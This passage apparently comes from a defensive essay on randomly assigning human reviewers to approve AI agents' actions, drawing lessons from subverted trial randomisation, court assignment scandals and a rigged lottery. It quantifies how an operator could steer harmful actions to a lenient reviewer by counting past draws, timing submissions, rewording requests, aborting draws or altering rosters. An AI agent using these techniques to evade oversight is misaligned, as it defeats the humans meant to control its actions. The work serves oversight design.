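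Most of the methods were simple. Staff read the sequence off a noticeboard, held envelopes up to a light, or opened one envelope after another until they found the treatment they wanted. Some phoned a central office and got several assignments in one call. One doctor had given up trying to work out a sequence when she found a colleague searching the lead researcher's files for it, and she helped him look.

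Few of those who predicted assignments seem to have wanted to falsify a result. One doctor wanted practice at a particular kind of hysterectomy. *Planning a clinical research study* describes trainees who held envelopes up to a bright light to avoid bothering senior colleagues late at night with the more demanding treatment.

*Subversion of allocation concealment in a randomised controlled trial* (Kennedy, Torgerson and colleagues, 2017) documents a case from a hernia surgery trial in Britain and Ireland in the mid-1990s. The new operation probably needed a longer anaesthetic, which made it seem less suitable for frail older patients. Clinicians assigned the first 327 patients using numbered envelopes. The median age was 59 in the group that got the new operation and 63 in the other group. Among the patients of three clinicians, the gaps were 15, 25 and 36 years. One surgeon's records showed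 that he or she had skipped some envelopes and used others out of order.

The trial then switched to a telephone service that gave out an assignment only after taking the patient's details. The age gap disappeared among the next 327 patients. A before-and-after comparison cannot prove that the switch closed the gap, but together with the skipped envelopes it makes an innocent explanation unlikely. The researchers left the three clinicians' results out of the final analysis.

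An organisation could look for a similar imbalance by comparing how risky the actions that reach each reviewer are. It should check each operator separately, because an overall figure can hide a large imbalance. The gap in the trial was four years overall but 36 years for one clinician.

### How far poor concealment distorts results

Schulz and three colleagues tried to measure how much poor concealment biases results in *Empirical evidence of bias* (1995). They compared 250 trials on pregnancy and childbirth from 33 meta-analyses, which pool the results of similar trials. Inadequately concealed trials exaggerated the effect of treatment by 41%, measured by the odds ratio, which compares the odds of an outcome in the two groups. An error of that size would make a useless treatment appear to cut the odds of a bad outcome by 41%. Trials that reported their concealment unclearly exaggerated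 the effect by 30%.

Larger studies have since found a much smaller distortion. *Association Between Risk-of-Bias Assessments and Results of Randomized Trials in Cochrane Reviews* (Savović, Turner and colleagues, 2017) analysed 2,443 trials and put the average exaggeration at 8%. *Compelling evidence from meta-epidemiological studies demonstrates overestimation of effects in randomized trials* (Wang, Parpia and colleagues, 2024) combined earlier studies, reached the same figure and called the effect modest. In nutrition research, *Empirical evidence of study design biases in nutrition randomised controlled trials* found no exaggeration on average.

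Part of the drop may come from how researchers grouped the trials. Savović and colleagues combined 143 trials at high risk of poor concealment with 1,267 that reported too little to judge, many of which may have concealed their assignments adequately. This grouping cannot explain the whole drop, because the 1995 study found a 30% exaggeration even among trials with unclear reports. *Empirical Evidence of Study Design Biases in Randomized Trials* adds that poorly concealed trials may have other faults that account for some of the difference.

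These averages are a poor guide to how much prediction could harm the random assignment of reviewers. Doctors may bias a trial for or against a new treatment. For example, a doctor who saves the treatment for the sickest patients makes it look worse than it is. Someone gaming the review of AI actions always wants approval, so the biases would not cancel out.

### Counting the cards

Hiding the sequence does not help if past assignments give it away. Many trials keep their groups equal with *permuted blocks*. In a block of four, two patients get treatment A and two get treatment B, in one of six equally likely orders:

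AABB, ABAB, ABBA, BAAB, BABA, BBAA.

Someone who knows where the block began and what the earlier patients got can always name the fourth treatment. They can also name the third if the first two matched, as in AABB and BBAA. The average number of certain assignments in a block is therefore

1 + 2/6 = 4/3,

which is one third of the four. Guessing helps with the rest. An observer who always bets on the treatment that has come up less often is right with probability 1/2, 2/3, 2/3 and 1 for the four patients in turn, or about 71% of the time.

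Kahan and colleagues cite a survey in which 16% of investigators admitted tracking past assignments to predict the next one. Kennedy and colleagues mention a trial that somebody subverted despite its central telephone service, probably because its blocks were predictable.

Schulz recommended varying the block size at random. Kahan and colleagues think this does not reduce the risk enough. *A roadmap to using randomization in clinical trials* (Berger, Bour and colleagues, 2021) also describes blocks of varying size as quite predictable.

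Assigning reviewers from a shuffled list has the same flaw. Suppose the software shuffles a list of ten reviewers, assigns the next one to each request, and reshuffles when everyone has had a turn. If seven have had their turn and the lenient one has not, that reviewer comes next with probability one third. Only three people remain in the pool, so the chance of approval rises as it does in a small team.

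| Reviewers dealt so far, all strict | Chance that the lenient one is next | Harmful action's chance of approval | Share of decks that reach this point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 10.5% | 100% |
| 5 | 20% | 16% | 50% |
| 7 | 33% | 23% | 30% |
| 8 | 50% | 32.5% | 20% |
| 9 | 100% | 60% | 10% |

The lenient reviewer comes last in one deck out of ten, so an operator that waits to be certain needs about ten decks, or 100 requests. An organisation with 1,000 requests a day gets through 100 in a few hours. The operator does not have to submit all the requests itself, provided it can see who reviewed each one.

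Counting past assignments to predict the next one is easiest for an observer who sees every assignment. Kahan and colleagues therefore advise against balancing treatments separately within each hospital, which 44% of the 152 trials they reviewed did. Using a separate deck for each team of reviewers creates the same weakness, because one operator may submit most of a team's requests.

Trials can also keep recruiters from learning past assignments. Approval software could withhold reviewers' names until the deck runs out, although operators would then have to use the software to ask about a rejection.

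### Courts that deal cases in order

Some American courts have assigned judges by drawing cards. According to the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Tennessee, its clerk used to draw from a shuffled deck with several cards for each judge, so one judge could get several cases in a row. Software now makes the assignments. At the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Ohio, the number of electronic cards with a judge's name matches that judge's share of criminal cases. *Rule 3.5 Duties of the Clerk as to Case Assignments* (1997) forbids the clerk to reveal the sequence of that court's cards unless the judges order the disclosure at a meeting.

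Counting cards is less useful when the deck holds more cards per reviewer. With five cards for each of ten reviewers, a perfect observer can be certain of only about 2% of assignments, compared with 10% when each reviewer has one card.

German courts often publish their rotas for assigning cases. The labour court in Suhl gives the first two new cases of one type to its fifth chamber, then moves to the next chamber (Arbeitsgericht Suhl, 2025). In Munich, one court's plan has more than 30 pages on how many cases each chamber takes per rotation (Landgericht München I, 2024). Such plans give litigants most of the information they would need to choose a chamber themselves.

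Litigants would still need to know how many cases had arrived that day, and in a busy court another filing could arrive before theirs. Documented examples of litigants timing a filing to a rota are hard to find, so the German plans show only that an opportunity exists. The opportunity is greatest in courts with few chambers. WIPO's *5.6.3 Venue, jurisdiction and case assignment rules* reports that the three busiest German patent courts have two or three panels each, so even a litigant who doesn't know the day's count has a good chance of reaching the preferred panel.

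Some of the plans contain rules that limit manipulation. At Landgericht Berlin II (2026), the time of arrival generally determines which chamber is responsible, and later changes to the case do not affect this. Under a labour court plan published by Justiz Sachsen (2026), all cases between the same parties that arrive on the same day go to one chamber, so filing several at once does not spread them across chambers.

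The Saxon plan counts any surplus from such a group towards the chamber's next block. If software used the same rule, an operator could send a strict reviewer a run of harmless related actions to keep that reviewer out of the next few assignments. Limiting how much related actions count towards later assignments would make this less useful.

### Choosing when to submit

Even if past assignments don't help predict the next one, the time of day may show who is at work. If the lenient reviewer shares the night shift with one colleague, an action submitted at night will go to one of those two. An operator could arrange this on purpose, but it could also happen unplanned if a scheduled job reaches the same risky step at 3 a.m. every night.

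For actions that can wait, the software can draw from the full list of reviewers and hold the request until the person it selects is at work. The time of submission then has no effect on who decides. But a request made on Friday evening may wait until Monday, so operators will be tempted to call more of their actions urgent.

German press law suggests what can happen when an urgent procedure is also an easy one. Courts there can grant a preliminary injunction without hearing the other side. *Forum Selling Abroad* (Bechtold, Frankenreiter and Klerman, 2019) reports that three of Germany's 115 regional courts dominate press cases, and that their judges seem unusually willing to grant such orders. The paper's evidence on press law comes from ten interviews with people found through personal referrals, so it may not be representative. Still, plaintiffs who can sue almost anywhere have an obvious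 reason to prefer those courts.

Many organisations would send urgent AI actions to a single person on call, as a court might leave urgent applications to a duty judge. If ten reviewers take a week each, the operator can look up the lenient reviewer's week and hold a harmful "emergency" until then, when it would have a 60% chance of approval. Hiding the roster is difficult because reviewers need to know when they are on duty and their colleagues need to know whom to call.

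Having three people on call and drawing one at random would cut the figure to 23%. Requiring two approvals would cut it to 3% (0.6 × 0.05) if the second person were strict, but the organisation would have to wake two people for every real emergency.

It could also limit what an emergency approval allows. If an agent reports that an intruder has taken over an account, the person on call could let the agent suspend the account for twelve hours but not delete it. A reviewer drawn at random from the other nine reviewers would then decide whether to extend the suspension. If all nine were strict, a harmful action would pass both reviews about 3% of the time. Later review cannot undo a deletion or recover money that has left the country, so actions like these need a second approval beforehand, even at night.

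Records of emergencies, like records of withdrawals, can reveal suspicious timing. If an operator's urgent requests cluster in the lenient reviewer's week, the operator should have to explain them, unless a real failure caused more emergencies for other operators that week too.

### Sharing the work without giving away the order

The simplest way to prevent card counting is to draw from all ten reviewers for every request, regardless of who had the last one. If nobody has tampered with the random numbers, past assignments don't help anyone predict the next one. Kahan and colleagues recommend the equivalent for trials, but only four of the 152 trials they reviewed reported using it. Researchers tend to want groups of equal size, even though unequal groups do little harm unless the trial is small.

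Uneven workloads matter most to reviewers over short periods. If ten requests arrive together and each is independently assigned to one of ten reviewers, three or four reviewers get nothing on average, and there is about a 60% chance that someone gets at least three. Over 1,000 requests, the busiest reviewer would typically handle about 115 and the least busy about 85. An organisation could probably tolerate that long-run difference, but a sudden queue may make a reviewer hurry, and patent examiners approved more applications when they were hurried.

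Georgia's court rule, *Part 3 · Assignment of Cases and Actions* (2025), is meant to give each judge an equal number of cases and to stop anyone from choosing the judge. These goals conflict if the clerk keeps the numbers equal at all times, because a judge with fewer cases than the others must soon get one, which makes the next assignment easier to predict.

Berger and colleagues prefer methods that allow a limited imbalance between group sizes. One is the *big stick design*, in which a fair coin decides each patient's treatment unless one treatment is ahead by a set number, in which case the next patient gets the other treatment. With a limit of two, an observer can predict a quarter of assignments with certainty in the long run. Blocks of four also keep the groups within two patients of each other, but they let the observer predict a third of assignments with certainty.

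Approval software could instead keep everyone in every draw and give better odds to reviewers with short queues. Suppose the reviewer with the shortest queue is twice as likely to be drawn as any other. An operator who waits until the lenient reviewer has the shortest queue raises the chance of drawing them from 1/10 to 2/11, and the harmful action's chance of approval from 10.5% to 15%. That is a fairly small increase in risk in exchange for shorter queues, and the organisation can calculate it in advance.

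A random delay before each draw protects a deck or rota only when other requests arrive in the meantime. If one arrives every minute, a delay of up to ten minutes will usually put several ahead of the operator's request, so the operator can't rely on a count to predict the assignment. If only two arrive an hour, the delay will usually change nothing. The delay would also have to last for hours to prevent someone from choosing a shift.

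Batching can divide work equally without making the order predictable. Under a Mississippi court rule described in *New Local Rules in Jefferson Davis, Lamar, Lawrence, Marion, and Pearl River Counties*, the clerk gives each new complaint a number but no judge. At the end of the day, the clerk rolls a die to decide which of two judges gets the first case, then draws from a box of index cards with the case names on them. Nobody can file in response to an assignment, because the clerk doesn't assign any cases until the day's filings are in.

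Software could do this every hour, shuffling a new deck for each batch. If it carried unused cards over to the next batch, operators could again predict assignments by counting cards. The Saxon labour court has this weakness, because a chamber that gets less than its quota one day makes up the difference at the start of the next.

Delays would add up for an AI agent that needs one approval after another. It would submit each request soon after one batch and wait most of an hour for the next, so a task with 20 approvals could take almost 20 hours. A related-action rule would avoid most of that wait, because only the first request would need a draw and the other 19 could go straight to the same reviewer.

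## Corrupting the source of randomness: court software in Bulgaria and a rigged lottery

Drawing from the whole pool for every request prevents card counting only if the draw is genuine. Someone who controls the software could skip the draw, repeat it until a particular name comes up, or calculate the result in advance. People suspected that draws were skipped or repeated in Bulgarian courts, and a lottery official in the United States pleaded guilty after calculating results in advance.

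### Assignment software in Bulgaria

Bulgarian courts use electronic systems to assign cases at random, partly to reduce corruption. In the early 2010s, each court ran its own system under the general authority of the Supreme Judicial Council, which manages the country's judiciary.

In March 2013 a committee of the Supreme Judicial Council began inspecting the systems at three large courts, starting with the Supreme Administrative Court. Two non-governmental organisations and an independent computer expert attended. *Huge Scandal in the Supreme Judicial Council* (Bulgarian Institute for Legal Initiatives, 2013) reports that the president of the inspected court, who was also a member of the council, disputed the committee's authority and its choice of organisations, and that the council then gave all future inspections to a different committee.

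In *Unauthorized Intervention in the Random Case Assignment Software is Possible*, BILI judged the software at the Supreme Court of Cassation adequate. At the Supreme Administrative Court and Sofia City Court, however, it found that someone could have manipulated an assignment without leaving a trace, which means a clean log from such software doesn't rule out interference. BILI had made only a few visits and lacked some of the information it wanted, so it could show that manipulation was possible but not that it had happened.

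According to the European Commission's *Bulgaria* (2015), the council introduced an automatic alert in 2014 that notified it whenever a court's system assigned a case, so that nobody could quietly repeat a draw until it gave the result they wanted. It was less clear what the council did with the alerts.

That November, no alert arrived for the insolvency of Corporate Commercial Bank, a high-profile case at Sofia City Court. The court blamed its internet connection. The national news agency BTA reported in *Check Finds Failure in Court Case Random Distribution System* that the council found no evidence for that explanation, and that one council member spoke of serious suspicions of manipulation. The European Commission wrote that the court appeared to have bypassed the assignment procedure. It added that the council had initially denied there was a problem, and had not made better security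 a priority after the 2013 checks exposed serious weaknesses.

A second insolvency case became a scandal within weeks, when the French ambassador publicly questioned how it had been assigned to its judge. BTA's *Judges Association Wants Case Allocation Software Replaced Immediately* reports that the country's largest organisation of judges demanded that courts stop using LawChoice, the program that assigned cases. The justice minister said that the government might design a replacement and donate it to the courts. Judges would then have relied on software from the government, which is often a party to their cases. Poland has such an arrangement. Its justice ministry kept the source code unpublished, and officials have the power to override the draw.

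Bivol, a Bulgarian investigative news site, found that the same lay juror, a member of the public who sits with professional judges, had sat in 24 of 27 cases heard by one of Sofia City Court's deputy chairs. It reported that a council inspection confirmed its evidence. Bivol put the odds against this at one in a number dozens of digits long, but didn't state how many jurors were in the pool. Even if the juror had a one-in-two chance of selection each time, 24 or more selections out of 27 would occur only about once in 40,000 attempts. Such a result all but rules out a fair draw among many jurors, but it doesn't show who interfered, or whether the program was rigged or a clerk ignored it.

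The scandals led to the dismissal of Sofia City Court's management, according to the European Commission (2016). In October 2015 the council introduced one central system for the whole judiciary, but the Commission criticized the council for having been reluctant to react to allegations against key judges (Novinite, *EU's 2016 Report on Bulgaria*, 2016). Six years later the justice ministry found that courts and prosecutors still applied random assignment inconsistently and sometimes departed from the regulations. The minister warned that an appeal court may nullify a decision if the panel that made it was formed improperly (BTA, *Justice Ministry Finds Disparate Practice in Random Case Allocation*, 2021).

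An organisation could likewise void any approval of an AI action that did not come from a proper draw, though checking before the action would be safer. The system that carries out the AI agent's actions could refuse any approval without a matching draw record, stored where the operator cannot edit it. In Sofia, the case could proceed even though the alert never arrived. If the system required a draw record, a lost connection would only delay the action, so nobody would gain by cutting the connection.

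### The lottery's director of security

Eddie Tipton was director of security at the Multi-State Lottery Association in Iowa and developed the random number generators that picked winning numbers. The Gazette, an Iowa newspaper, reports that he installed code on computers he supplied to several states. The code let him predict the results on certain dates, and he shared the numbers with associates who collected the prizes.

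A number generator can be predictable and still look random. Many programs start from a value called a *seed* and calculate a long series of numbers from it. The numbers pass ordinary tests for randomness, but anyone who knows the program and the seed can reproduce them. A programmer who secretly restricts the seed to a few values on one day of the year can bet on the few results possible that day.

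A draw for a $16.5 million Hot Lotto jackpot on 29 December 2010 exposed Tipton. Midpage's *State of Iowa v. Eddie Tipton* (2017), a summary of the Iowa Supreme Court's decision, lists the circumstantial evidence: Tipton had access to the number generators on 20 November, the camera footage had gaps, and someone later wiped the machines. According to Courthouse News, an appeal court also noted that he had played two sets of numbers, since either of two computers might produce the winning ones.

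As a lottery employee, Tipton could not claim the prize himself. Almost a year after the draw, and hours before the deadline, lawyers for a trust based in Belize presented the ticket but would not say who had bought it. According to GGB News' *Supreme court overturns rigging conviction*, the Iowa Lottery refused to pay and asked for a criminal investigation. The investigation stalled until October 2014, when investigators released video of a hooded man buying the ticket at a Des Moines petrol station. A tip from Maine identified him as Tipton.

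A jury convicted Tipton in 2015 of tampering with the draw and trying to redeem the ticket by fraud. In June 2017 the Iowa Supreme Court overturned both convictions. It dismissed the tampering charge because the state had investigated too slowly to qualify for an extension of the three-year time limit, and it sent the other charge back for a new trial. *Supreme Court's lottery ruling a lesson for Iowa law enforcement* (Laird, 2017) describes the decision as a warning to investigators who delay. Tipton was still sentenced, because he had already agreed to plead guilty to ongoing criminal conduct. *Iowa computer programmer gets 25 years for lottery scam* (FOX6) reports a sentence of up to 25 years and an order to repay more than $2 million.

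Investigators caught Tipton through the claim on the prize, not through any test of the winning numbers. At his trial, the defence wanted to show that the lottery's machines from 2011 and 2012 showed no signs of tampering. Prosecutors replied that the 2010 machines had run a program designed to erase itself, so clean machines from later years proved nothing. The trial judge excluded the defence's evidence, and the Supreme Court accepted that ruling. Investigators did find Tipton's code on a generator that Wisconsin had used for a draw in 2007.

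An organisation that draws reviewers should therefore keep a copy of the software and its settings from the time of each draw, stored where the people who maintain the software cannot delete it. It also shouldn't let the same person write the draw program, guard it and investigate complaints about it. If the organisation uses coding agents on its internal tools, it should ensure none of them can change the program that picks their reviewers.

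### Testing a secret draw in Brazil

People who cannot inspect the software can still test its results. Brazilian law requires courts to distribute cases by a public electronic draw, but the country's Supreme Court has repeatedly refused to disclose how its program works, according to *A Fair, Traceable, Auditable and Participatory Randomization Tool for Legal Systems* (Silva, Simplicio and colleagues, 2020). The court says the program assigns cases at random but gives justices with a larger share of past cases a lower chance of getting the next one.

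*Assessing randomness in case assignment* (Marcondes, Peixoto and Stern, 2018) examined 625,498 cases of 14 types that the court assigned between February 2008 and July 2017. The court has eleven seats, or "chairs", and a new justice inherits the previous one's cases. One chair received 37,605 appeals of a particular type and another only 9,569. But unequal totals alone are weak evidence that the draw was not random, because the court's president takes no part in it and a chair can stand empty after a justice retires.

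The statistical model therefore left out each chair when it was unavailable and accounted for its share of earlier cases. Marcondes and colleagues then used the model to estimate each chair's chance of getting the next case if all eleven had received equal shares in the past. Those chances should have been equal in a fair draw, but they differed for 13 of the 14 types of case, even at a 99% confidence level and after a correction for multiple comparisons. For most types the differences were too small to matter in practice, and no chair had more than a 30% chance.

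The study does not show that anyone rigged the program. The court sends some cases directly to the justice who is handling a related one, and the data had no column marking these cases. Such a column could have distinguished the effects of this rule from those of a faulty draw. Marcondes and colleagues add that an analysis of past assignments cannot show whether the draw in any individual case was fair.

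A log of reviewer draws should record the pool, the person selected, whether the software chose that person at random or by following a rule, and each reviewer's chance of being selected. Otherwise, someone who questions the results could spend months analyzing them and reach the same inconclusive answer.

### What the numbers can reveal

Suppose each of ten reviewers should get 10% of the draws. Over *n* draws, a reviewer's expected number of actions is 0.1*n*, and the standard deviation, which measures the usual variation around it, is

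√(*n* × 0.1 × 0.9).

In 200 draws, a reviewer should get 20 actions on average, with a standard deviation of 4.2. A reviewer with 35 actions is about three and a half standard deviations above that. By chance, a particular reviewer would get 35 or more in only about one in 1,300 sets of 200 draws.

However, an organisation that checks all ten reviewers would see at least one of them reach 35 in about one of every 130 sets. With 1,000 draws a day, it would get a false alarm roughly every 26 days. The organisation can require a larger gap before it investigates, or respond to the first alarm by examining the next few hundred draws.

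Smaller distortions take much longer to detect. The table shows how many draws it takes for the expected excess to reach three standard deviations, for an organisation that makes 50 draws a day.

| Reviewer's real share | Draws needed | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 81 | 2 days |
| 15% | 324 | 1 week |
| 12% | 2,025 | 6 weeks |
| 11% | 8,100 | 5 months |

Even after that many draws, the actual excess will fall short of three standard deviations about half the time.

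The usual formulas are unreliable for small teams, which need a different method. *Judicial Favoritism of Politicians* (2020) examines small-claims courts in the Brazilian state of São Paulo, which had an average of 1.74 judges each and about ten cases per judge in the data. A standard test would too often have found bias where none existed, so the researchers compared the real assignments with simulated ones that were certain to be random. The comparison supported the view that these courts assigned cases at random. An organisation could simulate its own draws thousands of times, using the real rosters, absences and unequal odds, and count how often chance produces a pattern as lopsided as the actual one.

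These tests all work best against someone who manipulates many draws. Suppose an insider sends five harmful actions to the lenient reviewer on a day with 1,000 draws. The reviewer would approve about three of the five, compared with about one approval every two days under a fair draw. The reviewer's total would rise from about 100 to between 104 and 105, which is too small a change to notice when the standard deviation is 9.5.

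Testing the riskiest actions separately would help. If the five were among 50 high-risk actions that day, the lenient reviewer would get an average of 9.5 of the 50 instead of five, a gap of about two standard deviations. After five such days, the gap would be nearly five standard deviations.

Someone in Tipton's position could predict draws without changing them, and these tests would not detect it because every reviewer would still get about 10% of the actions. Comparing how risky each reviewer's actions are, as with the ages of patients in the hernia trial, could reveal well-timed requests, but only after enough of them to form a pattern.

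### A draw that anyone can recompute

A verifiable draw lets people check each result without collecting hundreds of draws or trusting the machine that made them. Publishing the source code would not allow this, because an outsider cannot tell whether the organisation is running the published version.

The method relies on a *hash function*, which turns any text into a short code of fixed length. Changing one comma in the text produces a completely different code, and nobody can feasibly find a second text with the same code. Publishing a document's hash therefore commits the publisher to its content without revealing it, as long as the document is too unpredictable for others to guess.

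A draw among ten reviewers could work as follows.

1. The software freezes the action, including the exact command, its description and its risk class, and publishes the hash. This is the submission freeze.

2. It freezes the roster, a list of eligible reviewers numbered from 0 to 9, and publishes the hash of that too.

3. It announces which future random value it will use, such as the first one that a named public source publishes after 2:05 p.m.

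4. When that value appears, the software combines it with the two hashes, hashes the result and treats the new code as a number. The last digit of that number is the number of the assigned reviewer.

5. Anyone with the published values can repeat the calculation. With the frozen records as well, they can confirm that the action and roster match the hashes and that the assigned reviewer is the right person.

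More generally, the software divides by the number of entries on the roster and takes the remainder. A reviewer who should have better odds can be listed more than once. For instance, the earlier scheme that made the reviewer with the shortest queue twice as likely to be drawn would use eleven entries, two of them for that reviewer.

The order of the steps matters as much as the formula. If the random value were already public when the operator wrote the request, the operator could calculate which reviewer one wording would get, add a space, and calculate again. Ten attempts would give a 65% chance of reaching the lenient reviewer, the same as ten separately drawn copies of a request, and would raise the harmful action's chance of approval from 10.5% to about 41%. Software can test thousands of wordings almost instantly, so the operator could be nearly certain of reaching the lenient reviewer.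 The same would be true if the operator could see several random values before choosing which one counted.

### Where the random value comes from

The easiest source is a *public randomness beacon*, a service that publishes a new random value at regular intervals. Everyone sees the same value, and neither the organisation nor the operator produces it, but both have to trust whoever runs the beacon. Tipton could predict some lottery results, even though a lottery seems an ideal source of public random numbers.

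Combining two beacons makes prediction harder, because an insider at one would also need to know the other's value. But if the second beacon publishes after the first, its staff could see the first value and choose their own to get the combined result they want.

*Commit-and-reveal* schemes prevent that by making everyone choose before anyone sees another's choice. Silva and colleagues designed one for drawing judges and jurors, based on an older method for flipping a coin by telephone. In a version adapted to ten reviewers, numbered 0 to 9, each participant picks a secret number in that range and publishes a signed hash of it. Once all the hashes are in, the participants reveal their numbers and everyone checks them against the hashes. The software then adds the numbers, and the last digit of the total determines the reviewer. If three participants picked 7, 4 and 8, the total is 19 and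 reviewer 9 gets the action.

With only ten possible numbers, anyone could hash all ten and see which one matched. Each participant therefore adds a long random string, called a mask, to the number before hashing, and later reveals both.

One honest participant is enough to make the draw fair. Whatever the others' numbers add up to, each of the ten numbers the honest participant might pick leads to a different reviewer, and all ten are equally likely. If every participant colludes, they can choose the reviewer while the records look normal. Silva and colleagues consider this unlikely in a court because the defence and the prosecution can both take part and neither wants to help the other. For an AI action, someone with a reason to resist the operator, such as an internal auditor or a representative of the reviewers, would have to contribute a number.

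With both beacons and commit-and-reveal schemes, an operator who can read the roster can identify the reviewer as soon as the draw is over, and could then withdraw the action or put pressure on the reviewer. A *verifiable random function* can keep the result hidden for longer. It works like a hash function with a secret key. Only the key holder can calculate the result, along with a mathematical proof that it is correct. Once the key holder releases the proof, anyone can check it with the matching public key. The organisation could release the proof after the reviewer has decided.

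The key holder could still help a dishonest operator by testing different wordings before the freeze. To prevent this, the function should also use a beacon value that appears only after the freeze. The key holder then cannot predict the result before the freeze, and nobody without the key can calculate it. The organisation must commit to one key beforehand, since anyone able to choose among several keys could choose among several results.

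These methods add some delay and require a lot of engineering. Silva and colleagues published a working software library, so the calculations are not the main obstacle. An organisation whose reviewers know and trust the person running the draw may reasonably decide that a protected log is enough for ordinary actions, and reserve verifiable draws for actions that could do serious harm.

### What a correct calculation can miss

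In a commit-and-reveal scheme, the last participant to reveal a number can work out the result before doing so. If the draw would assign a strict reviewer, that participant can stop it by refusing to reveal the number. Silva and colleagues acknowledge that their scheme can identify who refused but cannot prevent the refusal. They suggest it may be possible to remove that participant and start again, which gives the attacker a redraw.

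Someone who can cancel one result this way reaches the lenient reviewer with probability 1 − 0.9^2, or 19%, up from 10%. The harmful action's chance of approval rises from 10.5% to about 15%. The operator is the most obvious candidate to cancel a result, and can be left out of the draw because verifying the result doesn't require contributing a number. If the operator takes part, the software should treat a refusal to reveal as a rejection of the action. A failed beacon or a crashed server can create the same opportunity, so the organisation should decide beforehand which later value to use instead and have the software record every interrupted draw.

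A valid calculation also doesn't prove that it was the only one. Someone could carry out five verifiable draws for five copies of an action and show the auditor only the one with the most convenient result. Publishing each draw under a sequential number makes missing draws visible, and matching actions by their effects can reveal the copies. Only a check before the action runs can protect against a court or company that assigns someone without any draw, as Sofia City Court appears to have done.

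The formula selects fairly from whatever roster it receives, so if an administrator leaves off strict reviewers, repeating the calculation won't reveal the omission. Hashing the roster prevents changes after the freeze, but it doesn't show whether the administrator compiled it fairly.

The organisation can make such changes harder by freezing the roster at a fixed time each morning, before anyone submits that day's actions. An operator could still plan ahead, so someone else should approve absences and compare them with leave records. If the assigned reviewer becomes unavailable later, the software can use the original random value to pick a substitute from those who remain, and record who reported the absence. This prevents a new draw, but a false absence would still change the reviewer. The organisation should also count how often each reviewer is missing from the roster when high-risk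 actions arrive, because tests of the random numbers would not reveal that a strict reviewer is regularly marked "unavailable" at those times.

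## Replacing the assigned reviewer by official decision: courts in Poland and Switzerland

A verifiable draw can prove that the software selected a reviewer fairly, but somebody may replace that reviewer afterwards. Such an override often has a good reason, since people fall ill, go on leave and change jobs. Courts in Poland and Switzerland assign judges by software and let officials change the result. Two Polish courts have asked the European Union's highest court about such changes, and a Swiss court gave researchers its records so that they could count the changes.

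### Poland's assignment software

Polish law requires courts to allocate cases at random within each category and to give judges equal shares, with exceptions such as a lighter load for a judge who holds another post. A program known by its Polish initials, SLPS, picks the judge with a random number generator. According to EU Law Radar's *Case C-159/25, Rowicz*, the justice ministry developed SLPS and the minister sets its rules by regulation. EU Law Radar also notes that a random number generator is not obviously an AI system, although CADE's *Court of Justice of the EU faces landmark question* describes SLPS as AI.

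The ministry has published a description of the program's algorithm but not the source code. EU Law Radar objects that courts normally presume an official procedure was followed properly until someone shows otherwise, which nobody can do without a way to check the program. The objection is sound, but a draw that anyone can recompute would address it better than publishing the code.

### One hundred cases sent back to the draw

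In 2024 SLPS assigned two appeals over late commercial payments to a judge of the Warsaw Regional Court. She later moved to another division of the court and asked to give up her old cases. The court's college, an administrative body, released her from 100 of them without giving reasons, according to TVN24's *Sprawa odsunięcia sędzi. Opinia rzecznika TSUE*.

The cases went back into SLPS, which redrew them among 17 judges. One judge, Aneta Łazarska, received 56 cases. Rzeczpospolita's *Sprawa sędzi Anety Łazarskiej i sądowego totolotka pod lupą Trybunału Sprawiedliwości UE* reports that she asked the court's president to spread the load equally and the president refused.

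If SLPS had given all 17 judges the same chance of getting each case, Łazarska would have received about six, with a standard deviation of 2.4, and a result of 56 would have been practically impossible. She could still have received 56 without anyone rigging the redraw. Polish law aims at equal shares, and a program that made up for past imbalances could send a run of cases to a judge who had previously received fewer than her colleagues. A record of each judge's odds at the time would show whether the program had done this.

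Łazarska now had the two appeals, and she doubted she was entitled to decide them. Her court asked the Court of Justice of the European Union whether a court formed in this way was still an independent tribunal established by law. The questions reached the Court of Justice on 26 February 2025, according to the Official Journal of the European Union's *Case C-159/25, Rowicz* (2025). Łazarska objected to the unexplained release, the ministry's role, the unpublished code, the uneven workload and the lack of any way for a judge to challenge an assignment.

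The objection to taking the cases away from the first judge matters most for the design of a draw. According to the referring court, the college had no legal ground to do so. EU Law Radar argues that a random draw after an improper removal disguises it, because the new judge appears to have got the case by chance. Even a perfect random number generator would not have helped, because the college had already decided that the first judge would not hear the case.

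### The Advocate General's opinion and the Court's judgment

On 19 March 2026, Advocate General Dean Spielmann advised the Court of Justice that EU law forbids national rules under which a college can take cases from a judge without fixed criteria or a statement of reasons. In his view, the judge's consent does not solve the problem, because it may result from pressure, a superior's expectations or collusion. The Court often follows an advocate general's opinion but does not have to.

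Spielmann accepted the draw itself, provided that safeguards prevent arbitrary use and outside interference. He considered the published algorithm and the reports of individual draws transparent enough, and did not take the secrecy of the code as evidence of interference. He saw the minister's role as general and organisational. He thought a judge needs no personal right to challenge an assignment, as long as the parties can raise the issue or the court can examine it on its own initiative.

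Rzeczpospolita's *System Losowego Przydziału Spraw nie jest idealny* (2026) reports that on 15 October the Court accepted the redrawn court as an independent and impartial tribunal established by law, even though the judge concerned could not challenge the reassignment. The Court added that SLPS should work under transparent rules that prevent arbitrary use and unauthorised interference.

The reported ruling and the opinion may conflict less than they appear to. Spielmann criticised the rules that allowed the release, and a court can be lawfully composed even if someone should have explained an earlier decision about its composition. The two do seem to differ on whether the judge's consent matters. Rzeczpospolita's account of the ruling includes the fact that the first judge had asked for her release, which made no difference to Spielmann. It would be risky to read the ruling as approving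 the removal of a judge who wanted to keep a case.

For AI actions, Spielmann's approach is safer to copy. Reviewers usually work for the organisation whose actions they review, so a reviewer who asks to hand back a request may be doing so because a manager suggested it. Writing down a reason takes a minute, but finding out later whether the consent was genuine could take weeks.

His view that judges need no right of challenge applies less well to AI review. It depends on a party to the lawsuit objecting to an irregular assignment. AI review usually has no such party, so the removed reviewer may be the only person with a reason to complain. That reviewer should get notice of the removal and a simple way to contest it before the action runs.

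### A judge on leave and a known substitute

An earlier Polish case shows how a routine absence can lead an official to reassign a case without a draw. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *S. (Modification de la formation de jugement)* (2024) concerned a claim for about €1 million against a retail company. SLPS had assigned the claim to one Warsaw judge, but on the day of the hearing in March 2019 she was on leave at her own request. The head of her division gave the case to that day's duty judge, who later dismissed the claim.

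Polish law allows a change of judge only if the original judge cannot hear the case or faces a lasting obstacle to doing so. The appeal court decided that the leave did not qualify. It also suspected the lower court of altering documents afterwards to cover up the irregularity. It described how someone could exploit such a replacement in a sensitive case. The assigned judge could set the hearing for a day when she would be on leave, and the case would pass to a duty judge whose name may be known in advance. The appeal court called this a theoretical possibility and did not claim that it had happened.

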